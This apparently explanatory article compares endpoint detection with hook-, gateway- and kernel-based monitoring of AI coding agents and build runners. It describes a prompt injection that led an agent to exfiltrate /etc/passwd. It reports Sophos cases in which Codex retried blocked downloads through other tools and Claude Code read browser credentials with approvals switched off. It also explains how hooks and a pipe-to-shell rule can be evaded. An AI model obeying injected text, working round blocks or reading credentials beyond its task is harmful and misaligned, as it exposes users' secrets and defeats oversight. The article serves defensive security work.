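# Runtime monitoring of AI coding agents and build pipelines, compared with endpoint detection and response

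## Coding agents, build pipelines and endpoint detection

A coding agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as shell commands or file edits, that tools carry out. Developers run coding agents on their own computers and on the servers that build and release software, using them to fix bugs, write tests and update third-party code. As it works, an agent starts processes, installs packages and uses passwords and access tokens that belong to a person or a company.

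A runtime monitor records and evaluates what a program does while it runs, rather than inspecting its code beforehand. A coding agent leaves little to inspect beforehand because, as *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains, the user states a goal in ordinary language and the model works out the commands only during the run. Many organisations already monitor their laptops and servers at runtime with endpoint detection and response (EDR). Whether EDR is enough for coding agents and build servers is disputed, and much of the case against it comes from firms that sell alternatives.

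### One task through the agent loop

*How the agent loop works*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, handles the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The agent's software runs the command in a shell and sends the output, which reports three failures, back to the model. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. Next it requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of `npm test`, and all three tests pass. Finally, the model writes a message to the developer without requesting another action, and the loop ends.

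Each of these requests is a tool call. The model can only propose a shell command, and a separate program has to run it and return the result, as OpenAI explains of its own shell tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the proposal contains the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit. Codex appends the command's output to the model's next input, under the same identifier as the request.

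An agent therefore leaves a fairly tidy record of its own. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the developer's home directory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. But the log doesn't track the processes that a shell command starts. `npm test` is a single tool call, and the test program it runs may start dozens of further processes that appear in the log only through any text they print. A command that runs under the developer's account could also alter the log, because that account can write to the directory where it is stored.

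The loop can go on for a long time. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls by Anthropic's account, and Bolin mentions hundreds in a single turn. (The two companies do not mean the same thing by "turn". For Anthropic it is one round trip of requests and results, while for Bolin it is everything between the user's message and the final reply, so turn counts from the two products are not comparable.)

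A person or a program can intervene between a request and its execution. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer must approve each file edit and shell command. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Developers can also approve commands in advance and attach hooks, code that runs before a tool call and can change or block it. Developers can easily approve too much in advance. The rule `Bash(npm *)`, for example, covers both `npm test` and the installation of any package on the public registry.

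When a rule denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message as the result and, Anthropic notes, typically tries a different approach. Trying another route after a refusal would look suspicious in a human intruder, but it is ordinary behavior for an agent, and a monitor has to allow for it.

Since tool results go back into the model's input, text written by a stranger can end up next to the developer's request. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. Zheng and colleagues staged an attack in which they told an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt that led the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the accounts on a Unix machine, and send it to an outside server. The command looked like a necessary step of the build. The attack needed no malware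 or break-in because the agent already had the tools and permissions to carry it out.

### The laptop and the build runner

An agent on a developer's laptop acts with the privileges of the person who started it, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes, so it can run any command the developer could. Over years of use, a working laptop accumulates credentials such as keys for logging in to servers, cloud accounts, tokens for publishing packages and open browser sessions. Some agents narrow this reach with a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command may touch. In Codex, these limits apply to the built-in shell tool, but Bolin states that tools from MCP servers (outside programs that offer extra tools to an agent) have to enforce their own. After a damaging action, Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but it cannot reverse a change to a remote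 database or a deployment.

The second place is the build pipeline. Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the automatic building, testing and release of software, usually each time a developer submits a change. One example is GitHub Actions, the CI/CD service of the code-hosting company GitHub. In GitHub Actions, a workflow is the whole automated process. A file in the project's repository defines the workflow, and an event, such as a new pull request (a proposed change to the code), starts it. A workflow contains one or more jobs, each of which is a set of steps that run on the same machine, the runner. A step is either a shell script or an "action", a reusable piece of automation that often comes from someone outside the project.

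*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) includes a short workflow from the drawing tool Excalidraw that illustrates the three levels. A pull request against the main branch starts the workflow. Its one job runs on an Ubuntu Linux runner and has two steps. The first step fetches the project's code. The second passes a GitHub access token to a third-party action, which measures the size of the finished program. Even this routine workflow puts outside code and a credential on the same machine. Steps in a job share a runner so that one can use what another has produced, but this also means that a harmful step can tamper with the material later steps use.

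A coding agent can run as a step in a build pipeline. Anthropic lists CI/CD pipelines among the places where Claude Code runs and says the agent's loop is the same there as elsewhere. In a pipeline, though, there is usually nobody at the keyboard to approve a command.

Most runners are short-lived, or "ephemeral". GitHub supplies a new virtual machine for each of its hosted runners, except the smallest size, which is a container on a shared machine. Organisations can also run jobs on their own machines, which do not need a clean instance for every job, according to GitHub's *Self-hosted runners*. Files and processes from one job may therefore remain when the next one runs. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* recommends single-job runners to organisations that add and remove machines automatically, partly because this limits what a job can find from earlier jobs. Anyone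 setting up monitoring should check which type of runner they have.

A runner is short-lived but can hold valuable credentials, because a job that releases software needs the means to publish it. GitHub stores such credentials as "secrets", and its *Secrets* page explains that a workflow can read only the secrets its author has explicitly included. Once a secret is on the runner, however, it has little protection. GitHub's *Compromised runners* describes how an attacker who can run commands there may print a secret from the environment variables or find it in a script on the disk. GitHub masks secrets in its logs, but an attacker can defeat the masking by printing a secret in two pieces. The job's own access token expires when the job ends, but the same page notes that an automated attack can send the token away and use it within fractions of a second. A copy of that page, also titled *Compromised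 runners*, adds that hosted runners do not scan for malicious code that a job downloads, such as a compromised library.

A runner's short life gives the defender only limited protection. It prevents an intruder from keeping a foothold on the machine, but an intruder can steal a credential without one, and any evidence on the machine disappears when the job ends.

### Endpoint detection and response

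Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that runs on a computer, records its activity, flags signs of attack and lets defenders intervene. An "endpoint" is any machine on an organisation's network where people or programs do their work, typically a laptop or a server.

The sensor is the part of an endpoint detection and response system that runs on the machine. The operating system notifies it of events such as a process starting, a program writing a file or opening a network connection, or a user logging in. For a new process, the sensor normally records the full command line, the user account and the parent process that started it. It sends these records to a central service, where analysts can search them and much of the detection takes place.

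Detection rules come in two broad kinds. Rules for known threats check an event against a list, such as network addresses that attackers have used before or cryptographic hashes of known malware (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). A match is strong evidence, but an attacker can evade the rule by renting a new address or changing one byte of the file. Behavioural rules describe a pattern of activity, regardless of which file is involved. A typical one would fire when a word processor starts a command shell that then downloads and runs a script, or when an unfamiliar program reads the browser's saved passwords and connects to the internet.

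EDR has long used behavioural rules as well as lists of known malware, so it is wrong to argue that coding agents defeat it because it only recognises known files. The better argument is that an agent's behaviour is ambiguous. Canale and Soulis observe that an agent holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, as do `npm install`, a code editor with a built-in terminal and an administrator's script.

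When a rule fires, EDR can kill the process or quarantine a suspect file, as well as report the event. It can also isolate the host by cutting all its network connections except the one to the EDR service, so that analysts can keep investigating.

All of this requires a sensor on the machine. StepSecurity, a company that sells security monitoring for build runners, writes that EDR protects servers and laptops but does not run on ephemeral GitHub Actions runners. This is plausibly true by default, since a new hosted machine comes with GitHub's software and not the customer's. But an organisation can install a sensor on its own runners, and GitHub lets customers of its larger hosted runners prepare machine images with tools already installed. Even then, a given EDR product may not work well on a machine that exists for only a few minutes.

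On Linux, EDR sensors and newer agent monitors often both use eBPF, which lets an administrator load a small program into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and attach it to an event such as a process starting or a file being opened. Before accepting the program, the kernel verifies that it will terminate and will not touch memory it has no right to. The program then runs each time the event occurs and can pass a record to ordinary software outside the kernel. Several research systems for tracing agents use eBPF because the programs they observe need no modification, whatever language they are written in. At this level, however, eBPF provides only system events, so a record can show that a shell opened a file but not why.

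### What happens when an agent installs a package

Modern software consists largely of packages written by other people. If the tests in auth.ts had failed because of a missing library, the agent might well have requested `npm install` with the library's name. This command sets off a sequence of events, and a monitor can observe different things at each point.

The package manager first chooses an exact version of the requested package. It gets a list of versions from the registry, the server that packages are downloaded from, and picks one within the range the project allows. It then does the same for that package's dependencies, and for their dependencies, so requesting one package can bring in hundreds of others.

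A lockfile shortens this step. It is a project file that fixes the exact version of each dependency and usually records its cryptographic hash. The package manager downloads each archive, computes its hash and stops if it differs from the recorded one. A match proves that the archive is the one the lockfile describes, but a version that was already malicious when it entered the lockfile will also match. The lockfile also does not help with a package that is new to the project, because there is no earlier entry to compare with. npm takes the hash of a new package from the registry and records it in the lockfile for later installs.

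After the download, the package manager unpacks the files and may run an install script, which is code that the package supplies and that runs automatically on installation. Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the particular machine. The script has the privileges of whoever ran the command, so it can read the developer's files on a laptop or the job's secrets on a runner. npm has traditionally run these scripts without asking, whereas pnpm, a rival package manager, has blocked dependencies' scripts since version 10 unless the project approves them. In Python, a prebuilt package, called a wheel, runs none of its own code during installation, but a package that arrives as source code can run code while it builds. Attackers who plant malicious packages have often used install scripts, but blocking the scripts does not remove the danger, because the package's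 ordinary code runs as soon as the tests load it.

Until some of its code runs, a malicious package produces nearly the same events as a harmless one. In both cases, the same process contacts the same registry over an encrypted connection and writes an archive to disk.

### Three questions for a monitor

Suppose that during such an install, a process reads a cloud credentials file and connects to an address the machine has never contacted. A monitor has to establish what happened, what caused it, and whether anyone wanted it.

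An EDR sensor or an eBPF program can usually show what happened, provided that it was running at the time and recorded the right events. The cause is harder to establish. The chain of parent processes may lead from a network connection back through the install script and npm to the agent, but it doesn't show why the agent requested the install. The reason could be the developer's request or a sentence in a README. Zheng and colleagues compare the two usual places to monitor an agent. A monitor inside the agent's software might record a successful call to run a script, while a monitor of the operating system records a shell writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither connects the event to the instruction behind it.

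Whether an action is wanted depends on the task. A deployment job has to read cloud credentials and contact a remote server every time it runs. If a developer asked a coding agent only to fix a test, the same two actions would justify an alert.

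## What endpoint detection sees of a coding agent

In a few seconds, a coding agent can generate many system events that the developer never sees. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), researchers at the runtime security vendor Sysdig, describe what they recorded when they ran Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI on instrumented machines. In one session, the agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds, each time starting a bash shell that ran a single command and exited. The developer saw one reply. In that time, the kernel registered 64 `execve` events, each marking a process beginning to run a program, along with several outbound encrypted connections and a process tree several levels deep.

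An EDR sensor that records process starts would capture most of this, but interpreting the records is harder. When security teams build a baseline for a program, they often assume that its code limits what it can do. An agent's actions depend on its prompt, which changes with every request, so Hernández and Lo Prete compare agents to interactive users rather than to conventional programs. They also state that many existing detections apply to agents without modification. A reverse shell, in which a shell on the victim's machine connects out to an attacker and takes commands from them, looks much the same whether a person, a script or an agent started it. Someone who already has EDR therefore needs to know which of its rules still distinguish attacks from an agent's normal work.

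### Attack rules that ordinary agent work sets off

EDR products commonly raise an alert when an editor starts a shell, a program reads stored credentials, or a program downloads a file and then runs it, all of which coding agents do.

The rule about shells suits a word processor better than a code editor, where an agent may start a shell for nearly every command. Canale and Soulis tried a simple rule of this kind on a developer's workstation, flagging any program that had an encrypted connection open and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The rule flagged Claude Code, but also the editor VS Code and explorer.exe, the program behind the Windows desktop, because both also start shells and hold encrypted connections.

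Evidence about credentials and downloads comes from customers' machines. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers seven days in June 2026 on Windows machines running the security company's behavioural engine. It counts the machines on which a process descended from an AI agent set off a rule. Among rules that block an action, those against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of hits and those against suspicious execution for 28.8%. Among silent rules, which record an event but let it proceed, the largest categories were evasion of defences, at 38.5%, and command and control (communication between malware and its operator), at 34.0%. Sophos attributes these hits to network calls, child processes and command-line patterns that agents and attackers have in common.

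The credential rule that fired most often blocks programs that use a Windows encryption service to decrypt a browser's saved credentials. In one example, Claude Code was automating a browser with an add-on called GStack, which started PowerShell to do the decryption. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule should have fired. In another example, Claude Code closed the browser's processes, ran a Python script that opened the browser's credential stores, and listed the credentials held in Windows Credential Manager. That agent was running with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off its approval prompts.

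The download rules stopped Codex from fetching and running a Python installer from python.org. Codex first used `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also download files. When a rule blocked the command, Codex tried again one second later with a different output path. About ten minutes later, it tried several more variations and then switched to `bitsadmin`, another built-in Windows tool, which a different rule blocked. Attackers favour both tools because they are already on the machine. The installer was legitimate, and agents typically try other ways to complete a task after a refusal.

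Sophos describes these data as a first pass and says the overall shift is not yet large. The percentages are shares of all hits, so they do not measure how often an agent sets off a rule or what fraction of the alerts were false. The analysts also could not confirm the reason for some hits. In one, the AI code editor Cursor ran a script that tried to write a file into the Windows startup folder, where the file would have run at every login.

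Exempting known agents from the noisiest rules would also exempt an agent that is following an injected prompt, which an attacker could use to read the browser's passwords. Sophos instead proposes tuning some rules for recognised agent behaviour and leaving others in force because the action is risky whoever performs it. The company has already adjusted one rule, written more than five years ago to catch a form of disguised PowerShell, because agents had begun to produce commands with similar formatting. The browser-credential rule is a harder decision because it breaks a widely used automation add-on, but relaxing it would expose every password the browser has saved.

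### The behavioural-twin argument

Tuning a rule only works if something in an agent's behaviour sets it apart from the other software on the machine. Canale and Soulis argue that the features used by simple rules do not. They describe a running program p by two sets of observations:

- β(p) is its behaviour: the shape of its process tree, its file activity, and the number, timing and volume of its connections.
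- ι(p) is its identity: anything that names a particular product or service, such as the publisher who signed the program or the host it connects to.

A detector that uses only a program's behaviour cannot distinguish a coding agent from an ordinary script that behaves the same way. Its input is the same for both, so it either flags both and raises a false alarm on the script, or flags neither and misses the agent.

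It is easy to write an automation script with the same process tree and connection pattern as a coding agent. Suppose an agent regularly contacts a model provider and passes commands to a shell. If a developer points the same program at a Python package index instead, it becomes an automation script, but its process tree and connection pattern don't change.

Canale and Soulis call the proof trivial, and it applies only where the two behaviours match exactly. Real agents may differ from real scripts in ways that a richer detector could measure. For example, a model typically streams its answer in small pieces, and the agent's next command tends to follow the end of that stream. They mention both features but leave them for future work. They have ruled out a reliable detector built only on process trees and the presence of connections. It is still unknown how well a detector with finer timing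 data would do.

### Twelve synthetic agents and their twins

Canale and Soulis measured the problem by running 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads five times each on one Windows workstation. The agents were short programs in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most kept a connection open to a real model provider and, every five seconds, contacted it with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell. No model ever answered. The AI components were software that is not an agent by itself, such as a script that queries a model but has no tools.

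Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, which reran the agent scripts but directed them at the Python package index, the npm registry and Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's cloud services. Five were ordinary developer tasks, including `npm install` and `git clone`. The last was a loop of git commands in a shell that had inherited a setting for a model provider's address.

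The researchers compared four detectors. A signature detector looked for the file names of known AI tools. An "interpreter rule" flagged any language runtime, such as Python or Node.js, that had a shell among its child or grandchild processes and a connection to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. An "any-process rule" applied the same test to every program. Their own software, Agent Detector, also used identity, checking whether a process connected to a known model provider and ran shells. It added evidence from configuration files and installed software.

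The table gives the majority outcome of the five runs under a standard user account. Precision is the share of flagged workloads that were agents, and recall is the share of agents the detector flagged.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detector | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
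| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins. They also flagged `npm install`, which is common on real laptops and runs shells while it downloads, but neither flagged `git clone` or the other three developer tasks. Both rules missed an agent whose model ran on the same machine and an agent that drove a browser instead of a shell. The precision figures depend heavily on how many twins the researchers included, and exact twins may be rare on a real laptop. Without the twins, the any-process rule would have flagged one of six harmless workloads, and its precision would have been 0.91.

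Agent Detector's perfect score makes it look better than it is, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall under the standard account is 0.74 to 1.00.

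The program can also miss agents that keep a connection open for more than a few minutes. Some model providers use a content-delivery network, whose servers carry traffic for many unrelated sites, so a connection's address does not identify the provider. Agent Detector then checks the DNS cache, where Windows temporarily stores the server names it has looked up. The relevant entries lasted one to five minutes, and an agent that keeps a single connection open does not look up the name again. The researchers intend the program to scan hourly, so it will usually miss such an agent.

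An agent that works in bursts is also hard to catch, because a scan can miss it while its connection is closed. In one test, an agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans run at random intervals. Agent Detector also missed an agent that reached its model through a relay server that wasn't on the tool's list. Both behavioural rules flagged that agent, because they don't depend on where a connection leads.

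An EDR sensor could avoid some of these timing problems because it records events as they occur. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that fires when a process looks up a model provider's name and then starts a shell. They tested neither that rule nor continuous EDR records, so their results do not show how well commercial EDR performs.

The bench also does not measure whether a detector can recognise a malicious act. The researchers designed Agent Detector to find unapproved agents and show their users the company's policy, and its findings contain no judgement of what an agent did. A security team that has approved Claude Code already knows it is on the laptop. The team needs to know whether Claude Code has just sent a private key to a stranger, and it cannot learn that from a detector that only finds the twelve agents on the bench.

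### The claim that EDR already suffices

Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, which sells EDR, argued in an interview for TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense* (2026) that defenders already own the technology they need. He said EDR can follow the lineage of behaviours, track every action on a running system and prevent an action before it happens.

He argues that a defender does not have to understand the model. An agent may try to contact an untrusted server because an attacker has hijacked it or because the model has made a mistake. In either case, the harm depends on whether the machine allows the connection. The model's reasoning is opaque, but it leads to commands and connections of the kind that EDR products have long recorded and blocked when human attackers caused them.

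This argument is persuasive for actions that an organisation never permits. If no developer's laptop should open a reverse shell, a sensor can stop one without any knowledge of the prompt. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* also offers some support. It reviewed a year of customer cases tagged as AI activity and confirmed 34. In nearly all of them, attackers had imitated the websites or software of AI brands to infect users with malware, which existing security controls are designed to address. However, the sample includes only cases that came to the analysts' attention, so it would miss a hijacked agent that raised no alarm.

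Zaitsev's argument is weaker for actions that are right in one task and wrong in another, such as reading a cloud key. A rule that treats them all the same would either stop ordinary work or let an attacker's instruction through. Defenders could instead alert on such actions and sort the alerts afterwards. Zaitsev told TechSpective that a detection with a 50% false positive rate used to be too noisy to release, but that automated triage now makes such detections usable. CrowdStrike also sells automated triage, and is itself the source of the claim that it is as accurate as a human analyst.

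The company's other statements narrow the claim. According to CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), a post from July, the company's systems "already observed the relevant process-level behaviors" when agents became a security problem. The post also announces a "pre-beta" feature that will connect each prompt to its effects on the operating system. It reports that agents on monitored machines were producing leads for the company's threat hunters at 2.5 times the rate of humans. A lead is only a reason to investigate, so the figure is a better measure of the hunters' workload than of the danger.

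Two weeks later, CrowdStrike acknowledged in *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) that much risky use of AI happens where traditional endpoint controls "can't see the prompt or the tool call". In September CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, which uses its endpoint sensor to link the user's prompt and the agent's tool calls to the system actions that follow. Zaitsev has predicted that this kind of visibility will become "as essential as EDR", IT Brief New Zealand reported. CrowdStrike sells both the sensor and the addition, so it has an interest in promoting both. But its claims about them are compatible, because the sensor could already record an agent's actions and the added product records the prompts and tool calls that led to them.

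None of this evidence comes from an independent test of an EDR product against a misbehaving coding agent. Sysdig, Sophos and CrowdStrike report on their own products and customers, and Canale and Soulis built the detector that performed best in their tests. An organisation can run a small test, for example by giving an agent a README that contains a harmless injected instruction, then checking what the EDR product records and whether it raises an alert.

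### The backdoored Claude Code extension

EDR is well placed to detect the kind of behaviour involved in an attack in October 2026. Developers can add extensions to the Cursor editor from an online marketplace. According to the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension were available there for around 11 hours on 29 October and may have affected up to 5,000 users. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains what the extension did. Hall writes for Phorion, the Mac EDR company that reported the backdoor.

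The attacker had inserted code at the start of the extension's main file. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded that file, before the developer used the extension. It first added the attacker's key to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that can log in to the account over SSH, a remote access protocol. It then tried to make sure the machine accepted SSH connections, and opened an outbound tunnel that let the attacker connect back. The code also sent information about the machine to the attacker and made itself persist across restarts.

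On many Macs, a mistake in the code would still have kept the attacker from logging in. Before turning on remote login, the code checked whether the setting was "Off". macOS shows that setting only to administrators, so for an ordinary user the check returned an error message without the word "Off", and the code skipped the step. As Hall notes, the process records of such a machine therefore show no attempt to turn on SSH. A detection rule for that command would have matched nothing, although the new key was already in place.

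Thoughtworks recommends alerts for unexpected changes to SSH keys, new startup mechanisms, unusual access to credentials, and editors that open tunnels to unfamiliar destinations. An endpoint sensor can record each of these. A developer might well ask an agent to add an SSH key, but coding work would rarely require an editor to add a key, open a tunnel to an unknown server and set the tunnel to reopen after a restart.

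Phorion's report does not by itself prove that EDR would have caught the backdoor on other machines. A security company may find malicious code through an alert on a customer's computer or by examining a published file, and only an alert would be evidence that behavioural detection worked. The attack also did not depend on the agent's decisions, because the malicious code was part of the extension and would have run even if the developer had never typed a prompt. The incident is a good reason to keep EDR on developers' machines, but it shows little about how well EDR works when an attacker persuades an uncompromised agent to misuse its ordinary tools.

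### Missing events, missing attribution and missing requests

A monitor has to establish what happened, what caused it, and whether anyone wanted it. An EDR record can fall short on any of these, and each gap has a different remedy.

Missing events are the easiest problem to check for. Canale and Soulis ran one agent inside WSL 2, a feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows. None of their four detectors found it, because its processes and connections did not appear in the tables that Windows keeps. Containers and other virtual machines can hide an agent in the same way. A security team can find these gaps by having an agent carry out a known list of actions and checking the EDR records for each one. If actions are missing, better detection rules will not help, and the team needs a sensor inside the virtual machine or a wider set of recorded events.

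Even a complete record of events may not identify which ones came from an agent. Claude Code and Codex run as their own executables, but Gemini CLI runs in the Node.js interpreter, which other programs on the machine also use. Hernández and Lo Prete had to work out installation paths and process ancestry for each agent before they could write any rules about agents. Some EDR products now do part of this work. Canale and Soulis report, for example, that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint discovers agents from a list of named products. A home-made script that calls a model is not on such a list.

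Process ancestry can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Canale and Soulis used a coding agent to operate their bench, and in an early run Agent Detector attributed a test program to that coding agent. The coding agent had started the test, so the process tree supported the attribution, but the result was useless for the experiment. On a laptop, the same user account covers both what the developer types and what the agent runs. When CrowdStrike (2026) announced a further product in November, it wrote that policy and log-based tools "can't tell a rogue agent from the person running it".

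Once a monitor can identify the agent's processes, fairly simple rules become useful. Hernández and Lo Prete have rules that fire when an agent reads a sensitive file, when someone starts an agent with its safety controls switched off, and when any process outside the agent opens the directory where the agent keeps its settings and access tokens. The last rule would be impossible without identifying the agent's processes, because the agent opens that directory all the time.

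Even a complete and correctly attributed record of system events doesn't include what the agent was asked to do. A prompt injection takes effect inside the model, where the kernel can't observe it, so Hernández and Lo Prete look for its consequences, such as the agent reading a credential file it should not have read. This is enough when no task could justify the action. For other actions, a team has to consult the prompt and the tool calls, which the agent's own software holds.

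For example, when Cursor tried to write to the startup folder with a script, Sophos's records identified the agent, the command and the file the script was trying to create. The analysts did not have the script's contents, which would have shown what was to start at login. Only the developer's request could have shown whether anyone had asked Cursor to do this.

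## Choosing what to record

In the Cursor case, the tool call that created the script might have contained the script's text, and the agent's conversation log might have shown whether anyone had asked for it. A team has to decide in advance to keep such records, because they may be gone by the time an alert arrives.

### Seven layers of evidence

The table compares seven layers of evidence that a monitor can collect about a coding agent.

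| Layer | Fields to log | An attack visible there | Blind spot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and content read | Prompt, session and prompt identifiers, source and text of each file or page | A README with a hidden instruction to send out `/etc/passwd` | Which passage the model acted on | Large volumes of sensitive text |
| Tool calls and approvals | Tool, full arguments, working directory, result, permission mode, source of the approval | A command that downloads a script and pipes it into a shell | What a launched program does | Secrets in arguments, and a delay if a check runs first |
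| Processes and lineage | Program, command line, user, start time, parent process | An install script that starts a reverse shell | Why the agent ran the command | Many events, and usually administrator rights for the sensor |
| File reads and writes | Requested and resolved path, type of access, process | A test program that reads `~/.aws/credentials` | What the program did with the contents | Builds open thousands of files, so a team must select paths |
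| Egress | Process, host name, address, port, time, bytes sent | An upload to a server the project has never contacted | Encrypted contents, and theft through a permitted site | A baseline that someone must maintain |
| Credentials and tokens | An identifier for the credential (never its value), the process that read it, and the service, action and source address at each use | A stolen cloud key in use from an unfamiliar address | Misuse from the developer's own machine | Audit logs from every service involved |
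| Agent configuration | Old and new instructions, settings, hooks, plugins and tool servers, and the process that changed them | A package that adds its own tool server to the agent's settings | A remote tool server that starts behaving differently | Few events, but ordinary updates also need review |

Every record should include identifiers that tie it to a session and, where possible, a request. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* shows what Claude Code passes to a monitoring script before running `npm test`. The script receives identifiers for the session, the prompt and the tool call, along with the working directory, the permission mode, the tool's name and the full command. Claude Code's exported telemetry also includes the prompt identifier, so a team can match the two records without relying on timestamps. Kernel events are harder to match because they have no prompt identifier.

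Some log fields are easy to misread. The event for a submitted prompt also fires on turns that Claude Code starts by itself, so it does not prove that a person typed anything. The permission mode labeled "Manual" in the interface is passed to hooks as "default", so a search of the logs for "manual" would find nothing. The record of an approval should also include its source, because a developer's approval of every `npm` command months ago is poor evidence that they wanted the package the agent is installing today.

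For file access, the monitor needs to record both the path the program requested and the path it resolves to. A project can contain a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. If a link called `notes` points to `~/.ssh`, a rule that checks only the requested path will treat a read of `notes/id_ed25519` as ordinary project work.

Stolen credentials are often used from another computer. The laptop's records may show that a process read a cloud key, but if someone uses that key from elsewhere an hour later, the evidence will be in the cloud provider's audit log. Defenders can also plant a honeytoken, a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use and that triggers an alert when someone tries it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, offers honeytokens for developers' machines, according to Help Net Security's *How security teams are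 getting credential visibility into developer endpoints*, which reads like the company's own announcement.

Monitoring should record configuration changes in a separate layer because one small edit can affect every later session. An attacker can add a hook to the agent's settings that runs code whenever a chosen event occurs, or change the model provider's address to redirect the developer's prompts to another server. Help Net Security describes a 2026 campaign called TrapDoor that spread through npm, PyPI and the Rust registry Crates.io, and used the configuration files of AI coding assistants for persistence.

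### Four places to collect the records

A monitor can collect records from the agent's own logs, from hooks, from a gateway that carries traffic between the agent and the model, or from a kernel sensor. These sources differ most clearly when an agent writes a script and then runs it.

| Collection point | Can it stop an action? | Does it rely on the agent's software? | What it records of the script |
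|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's logs and telemetry | No | Yes | The tool calls and any output |
| Hook before a tool call | Yes, for the calls it covers | Yes, to call the hook and describe the action correctly | The launch command, and the text if the agent wrote it through a covered tool |
| Gateway | Yes, by withholding or changing the model's reply | Partly, because the agent's software reports the results | The text if the model supplied it, and any output sent back |
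| Kernel sensor | Some products can, while others only raise alerts | No, although it may need help to identify the session | The processes, file access and connections, as far as the sensor records them |

Suppose the agent writes `fix.py` and then asks to run `python fix.py`. A hook can inspect the script when the agent writes it, but malicious behaviour is hard to find by reading code, and the script may download the harmful part later. A kernel sensor can record the script opening an SSH key and connecting to a server, whatever its code looks like. Vaughan (2026), in *PermissionRequest Hooks as a Programmatic Policy Engine*, quotes a warning from OpenAI's documentation that the model can get around a hook "by writing its own script to disk".

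An attacker can also hide a command behind an ordinary tool call. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` assigns to it. If an attacker has changed that file, the tool call still contains only `npm test`.

The online guide Agentic Software Engineering used to recommend gateways but now prefers hooks. It argues that a gateway cannot observe local file edits, slash commands or traffic with MCP servers, because these take place in the agent's own environment. This is true of the actions themselves, but a gateway can record the model's request for an edit and the agent's report of the result, because both pass between the agent and the model. It cannot check that the edit took place as reported. It also misses any agent that connects directly to a model provider, so a team that depends on a gateway has to block direct connections.

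Hernández and Lo Prete argue for kernel sensors because an agent's built-in controls run in its own process, and a manipulated agent may turn them off. Their employer sells kernel monitoring, but the reasoning is sound as long as the agent lacks administrator rights. An agent that can run commands as the administrator with `sudo` may be able to stop the sensor too. A sensor that reacts only after an event can kill the process that read a key, but the key may already have left the machine.

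An organisation that already has EDR on its laptops has much of the kernel evidence. Hooks or agent telemetry would add more than a second kernel sensor would, because they record the prompts and tool calls that EDR misses. On a build runner without EDR, kernel records should come first, since an installed package can do damage that never appears in a tool call.

### Prempti and its verdicts

Prempti is an experimental monitor that works entirely through hooks. It comes from Falco, an open-source project that applies detection rules to activity on servers and in containers. The Falco team introduced it on 12 May 2026, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco. At launch it supported Claude Code on Linux, macOS and Windows, with Codex support planned.

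Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, describes the route a tool call takes. If Claude Code is about to run `curl https://example.com/install.sh | bash`, which downloads a script and runs it immediately, the steps are as follows:

1. Claude Code calls Prempti's hook before it runs the command.
2. An interceptor sends the request to Falco through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The request becomes an event with separate fields for the tool, the command, the file path and the working directory.
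3. Falco's rule engine compares the event with the team's rules.
4. Any matching rules produce a verdict of "deny", "ask" or "allow".
5. The interceptor returns the verdict to Claude Code, which blocks the command, asks the developer or proceeds. After a denial, the agent receives an explanation that it can show to the developer.

Each rule has a condition and a tag that sets the verdict. According to Falco's guide for rule authors, if several rules match, "deny" overrides "ask", and "ask" overrides "allow". If no "deny" or "ask" rule matches, the call goes ahead. Prempti therefore blocks only what someone has thought to prohibit, so an unfamiliar attack passes by default.

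The example rule in Grasso's announcement shows how hard it is to write rules for shell commands. It blocks any Bash command containing `| sh`, `| bash` or `| zsh`. Someone could evade it by leaving out the space after the pipe, and the version CNCF published adds patterns without the space. Both versions would also block `cat installer | sha256sum`, a harmless command that computes a file's hash, because `| sha256sum` begins with `| sh`. Neither version would match a command that saves a script to a file and then runs it.

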